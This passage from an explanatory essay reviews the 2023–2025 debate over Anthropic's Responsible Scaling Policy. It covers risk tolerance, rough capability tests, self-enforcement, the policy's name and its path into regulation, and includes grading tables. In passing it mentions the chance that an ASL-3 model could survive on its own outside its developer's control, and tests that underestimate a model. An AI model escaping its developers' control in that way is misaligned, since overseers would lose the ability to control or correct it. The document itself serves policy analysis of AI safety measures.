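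He was less sure about a partial pause. A temporary ban on large training runs, for example, might not stop chip production or improvements in algorithms, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He liked scaling policies because people who thought the risks were remote or small could support them too. These people would only have to agree that some conditions would justify a pause, and the conditions could change later.

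One reader objected to Karnofsky's description of responsible scaling policies as a "robustly good compromise". The reader wrote that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take. Karnofsky answered that broad appeal counts in a proposal's favour but isn't decisive.

Hubinger, Christiano and Karnofsky all said that governments would have to go further than companies would voluntarily, which suggests they weren't simply promoting Anthropic. Still, none of them could judge the policy as an outsider.

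### How much risk is acceptable?

Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, published the most systematic criticism on 25 October. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023), he compared such policies with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. Under ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then looks for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each possibility is, and makes changes until the remaining risk is acceptable. Campos argued that Anthropic had skipped the first step, because it named capabilities that would require more protection but never said what probability of catastrophe it was willing to impose on other people.

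Campos gave the example of Anthropic's judgement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the outside world, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic could show the chance was below one in a thousand, and he found one in a hundred alarming. The vagueness also protects the company, because if something "unlikely" happens, nobody can tell whether it managed the risk badly or was unlucky. For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years.

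He also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Their estimates ran as high as 5 percent. This was an informal survey of people he knew, so the number deserves little weight by itself. The estimates also assumed that companies would measure systems with 2023 methods, and a company using those methods might mistake a much more dangerous system for an ASL-3 one.

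A frustrated supporter replied under his essay. The supporter agreed that existing policies were insufficient, but thought what mattered was whether they made better regulation more likely.

A more direct defence is that any risk estimate for an ASL-3 model would have been a guess. Engineers understand a reactor's parts and how they fail, whereas nobody had knowingly built an ASL-3 model or could explain how existing models worked. Campos had anticipated this objection. He pointed out that nuclear engineers were already making such estimates in the 1970s, when they too understood rare accidents poorly, and that they got better with practice. He seems to have been right, because Anthropic could have published a guess and labelled it as one, and outsiders could have argued about whether the risk was acceptable. Campos suggested questions for a panel of forecasters, such as the annual chance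 that China, Russia or North Korea would steal an ASL-3 model.

### Rules that depend on rough tests

Even supporters admitted that the tests were weak. Christiano called them "extremely rough and preliminary". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI made a stronger criticism in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper that first appeared in October 2023. He argued that scaling policies need a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a reliable test for each, and that nobody had either. Campos worried about failures that testers wouldn't think to look for, and noted that the engineers at Chernobyl hadn't believed such an accident was possible.

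Hubinger thought gaps in the tests mattered less than they seemed, because he expected most dangerous capabilities to arrive at around the same time. If so, a company could measure the ones that policymakers found easiest to understand and still get a warning. He added that researchers could check whether the capabilities were correlated, and change course if they weren't. Anthropic's tests on Claude 3 Opus produced uneven results, which only partly supported his view.

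A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that the demand for concrete proposals would lead companies to measure whatever was easy to measure and, under pressure for results, to start mistaking the measurements for understanding.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the policy clause by clause in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (Mowshowitz, 2023). He distrusted the assumption behind the sixfold buffer that capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute. If a model overshot a safety level despite the buffer, he thought testing more often and enlarging the buffer would not be enough. He argued that the overshoot would show that Anthropic had misunderstood how capabilities scale, so from then on it should treat every model as at least one level more dangerous than the tests indicated.

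Mowshowitz also worried about what he called a "takesies-backsies" clause, which let Anthropic decide that a test had been too cautious after a model had triggered it. But he recognized that if a company can never reverse such a result, its staff will try to avoid triggering the test. He gave Anthropic credit for accepting burdens, such as planning its finances around a possible pause and not counting a model's trained refusals as evidence that the model was below ASL-3.

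Miotti also objected to where scaling policies place the burden of proof. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that an activity is safe before going ahead. Under a scaling policy, he argued, AI development continues until someone has clear evidence of danger. A defender of Anthropic's approach replied in an online discussion that making a company test its models does put the burden on the company. The company argues that its model is probably safe because it looked for certain abilities and didn't find them. This defender thought the overall risk would stay below 1 percent while that argument held, but expected the argument to fail at some point.

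Miotti's description slightly oversimplified the policy, because Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 already called for positive evidence of safety. But the company moved towards his position in May 2024, when it accepted more of the burden of proof.

### A company that checks itself

Just before the British summit, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been pessimistic about advanced AI, compared Anthropic's policy with those of five other companies. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he called Anthropic's the best but said he would still give every company an F, with some getting "a much higher F grade than others".

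Soares wanted governments to set up a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company posed, separately from the value it offered. In principle, the company would then pay the public a kind of insurance premium for that risk. He thought this was necessary because every company says it is being careful enough, and written policies don't show whether it is. Matthew Gray, who read the companies' submissions more closely for MIRI, found the details similarly hard to judge. For example, if one company offers up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another offers up to $20,000, it's hard to know whether the difference matters.

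Soares also raised a problem that a single company's policy can't solve. He had seen no plan for what governments should do if the tests triggered and the leading developers stopped, but small research groups weren't far behind.

Miotti objected that a company with a scaling policy decides for itself how much risk to take and how to manage it, and that nothing happens if it breaks its word. He also wrote that such policies needn't say how a company will respond to a dangerous model, but this criticism doesn't fit Anthropic, which had set out a procedure for pausing. He was right about enforcement, and the doubts about the Long-Term Benefit Trust made that problem look worse.

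Supporters largely agreed that voluntary commitments would not be enough. METR, then called ARC Evals, had written in September that it expected them to be insufficient, and that it had designed scaling policies as a first step for companies already concerned about safety. Christiano thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. One critic welcomed such statements but wanted them in the policies, not only in essays about the policies. That seems a fair request, since an official who reads a company's policy may never see the essays.

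### The name and its effect on regulation

The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Miotti quotes, thought "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who came up with "clean coal". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* that a good part of his concern was about the term itself. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying it wrongly suggested that companies can clearly scale responsibly and should keep scaling by default. Soares would have preferred the opposite default, in which developers would promise not to scale further unless specified conditions showed they really needed to.

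Critics proposed other names. Campos wanted "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and Mowshowitz said he would accept "Conditional Pause Commitments". OpenAI had already called its own planned document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because, it said, capabilities can increase dramatically without much scaling. Anthropic had addressed that problem by defining scaling broadly, but the definition was in a footnote and doesn't change how people understand the name.

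Christiano conceded most of this point. He argued that even if good policies cut the risk tenfold, private companies might still be causing a 1 percent risk of extinction, and he thought it reasonable to complain that this wasn't "responsible". But he saw some value in making companies defend the word in public.

The dispute over the name mattered because the name could affect legislation. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version of these policies as law. He thought policymakers would have trouble telling it from a strong version, since neither would specify how much risk it allowed. He wanted each policy to carry a disclaimer that it wasn't a recommendation for public policy.

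Hubinger predicted nearly the opposite. He argued that once 80 percent of companies have committed to a standard and the rest are charging ahead recklessly, governments have an obvious problem to solve and are good at solving it. Karnofsky thought the risk of weak laws was fairly low. He argued that legislators would treat the industry's own policies as a minimum if the public wanted strict rules, and that otherwise a law with even a conditional pause would be a major benefit. The supporter who replied to Campos added that lawmakers would get many chances to improve early rules as AI became more important to the economy, but Campos thought there was too little time for that.

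Voluntary policies spread and then led to law. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), twelve companies had published such a policy and twenty had agreed to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that California now requires large developers to publish these frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own. Hubinger had hoped for roughly this path, but a law that holds each company to rules it wrote itself is also close to what Campos feared. In early 2025, a reader who returned to Hubinger's essay suggested that voluntary policies weren't "pauses done right" but that policies backed by international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government had been part of his plan from the start.

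### Two comparisons with British guidance

On 27 October 2023, the main AI companies published their safety policies at the request of the British technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government released its own guidance the same day. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains 42 practices in nine categories, from responsible scaling to labels for AI-generated material.

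Within days, a group of 15 researchers had graded six of the companies against it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results in *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people checked every score. The table converts the percentages into letter grades on the researchers' scale and adds the rankings by Soares and Gray.

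| Company | Score from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Grade | Soares's ranking | Gray's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| Amazon | 58% | E | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | F | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic did especially well on responsible scaling because it was the only company that had published a policy. The score covers the company's whole submission, though, and Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over training data, where it seems to have misread the government's question as being only about data from its users.

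The B from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues is compatible with the F from Soares, because they asked whether companies matched the government's list, while he asked whether the companies' policies would keep the risk tolerable. The list was also a fairly gentle standard, since the government wrote that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, looked at the Responsible Scaling Policy alone. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, chose the parts of the British guidance on scaling that they considered essential for reducing catastrophic risk. They gave no scores, but their judgements were fairly clear:

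| Practice in the guidance | Judgement of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Good combination of tests and forecasts, though tests may underestimate a model |
| Monitor models during development and after release | Decent during training; too reliant on automated detection afterwards |
| Define risk thresholds | Too vague to verify, and probably too high |
| Proceed only with safeguards in place | A strength, but short on detail |
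| Tell governments when a model crosses a threshold | Largely missing |
| Prepare to pause | A strength that other companies should copy |
| Let outsiders verify compliance | Starts too late, at ASL-4 |

They found only one promise about government reporting, which was to consult authorities before loosening the rules in an extreme emergency. They overlooked Anthropic's plan to involve law enforcement in the most serious cases of misuse, but that plan concerns customers' conduct. They were right that Anthropic hadn't promised to tell any government when a model became dangerous.

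Their most interesting criticism was a quantitative version of Campos's complaint. Regulators in other industries limit how often accidents may kill at least 1,000 people, which is about where Anthropic's definition of catastrophe begins. The most permissive limit Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite is one such accident in 10,000 years, which the British safety regulator set in 1991 and later tightened. The strictest, from the Czech Republic, is one in 10 billion years. They tentatively suggested placing the ASL-4 threshold somewhere in this range and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. Even under the most permissive limit, a model would then reach ASL-3 if, without safeguards, it created a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster each year.

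Anthropic's early guess was that at ASL-4, AI would be the main source of risk in some area. The researchers took this to mean that AI would have to add as much risk as all other sources combined. They cite an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster of this size is more than 1 percent a year, so a model could add almost that much risk and still fall short of ASL-4. This is about a hundred times the most permissive limit elsewhere. The threshold would also move with the background risk. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk from other sources to 10 percent a year, AI would have to add another 10 percent to reach ASL-4.

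Nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-million risk from a language model, and the researchers acknowledged that such low probabilities are hard to measure. They recommended using descriptive thresholds as well, and thought a government or industry body should eventually set the figures. They were also judging what Anthropic itself had called a guess. Still, the gap is large enough that better measurement might not close it.

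More recent assessments repeat the criticism. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports that researchers still found such policies too vague to verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Campos co-wrote, gave Anthropic's later policy the highest score of twelve, 34 percent. However, no company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.
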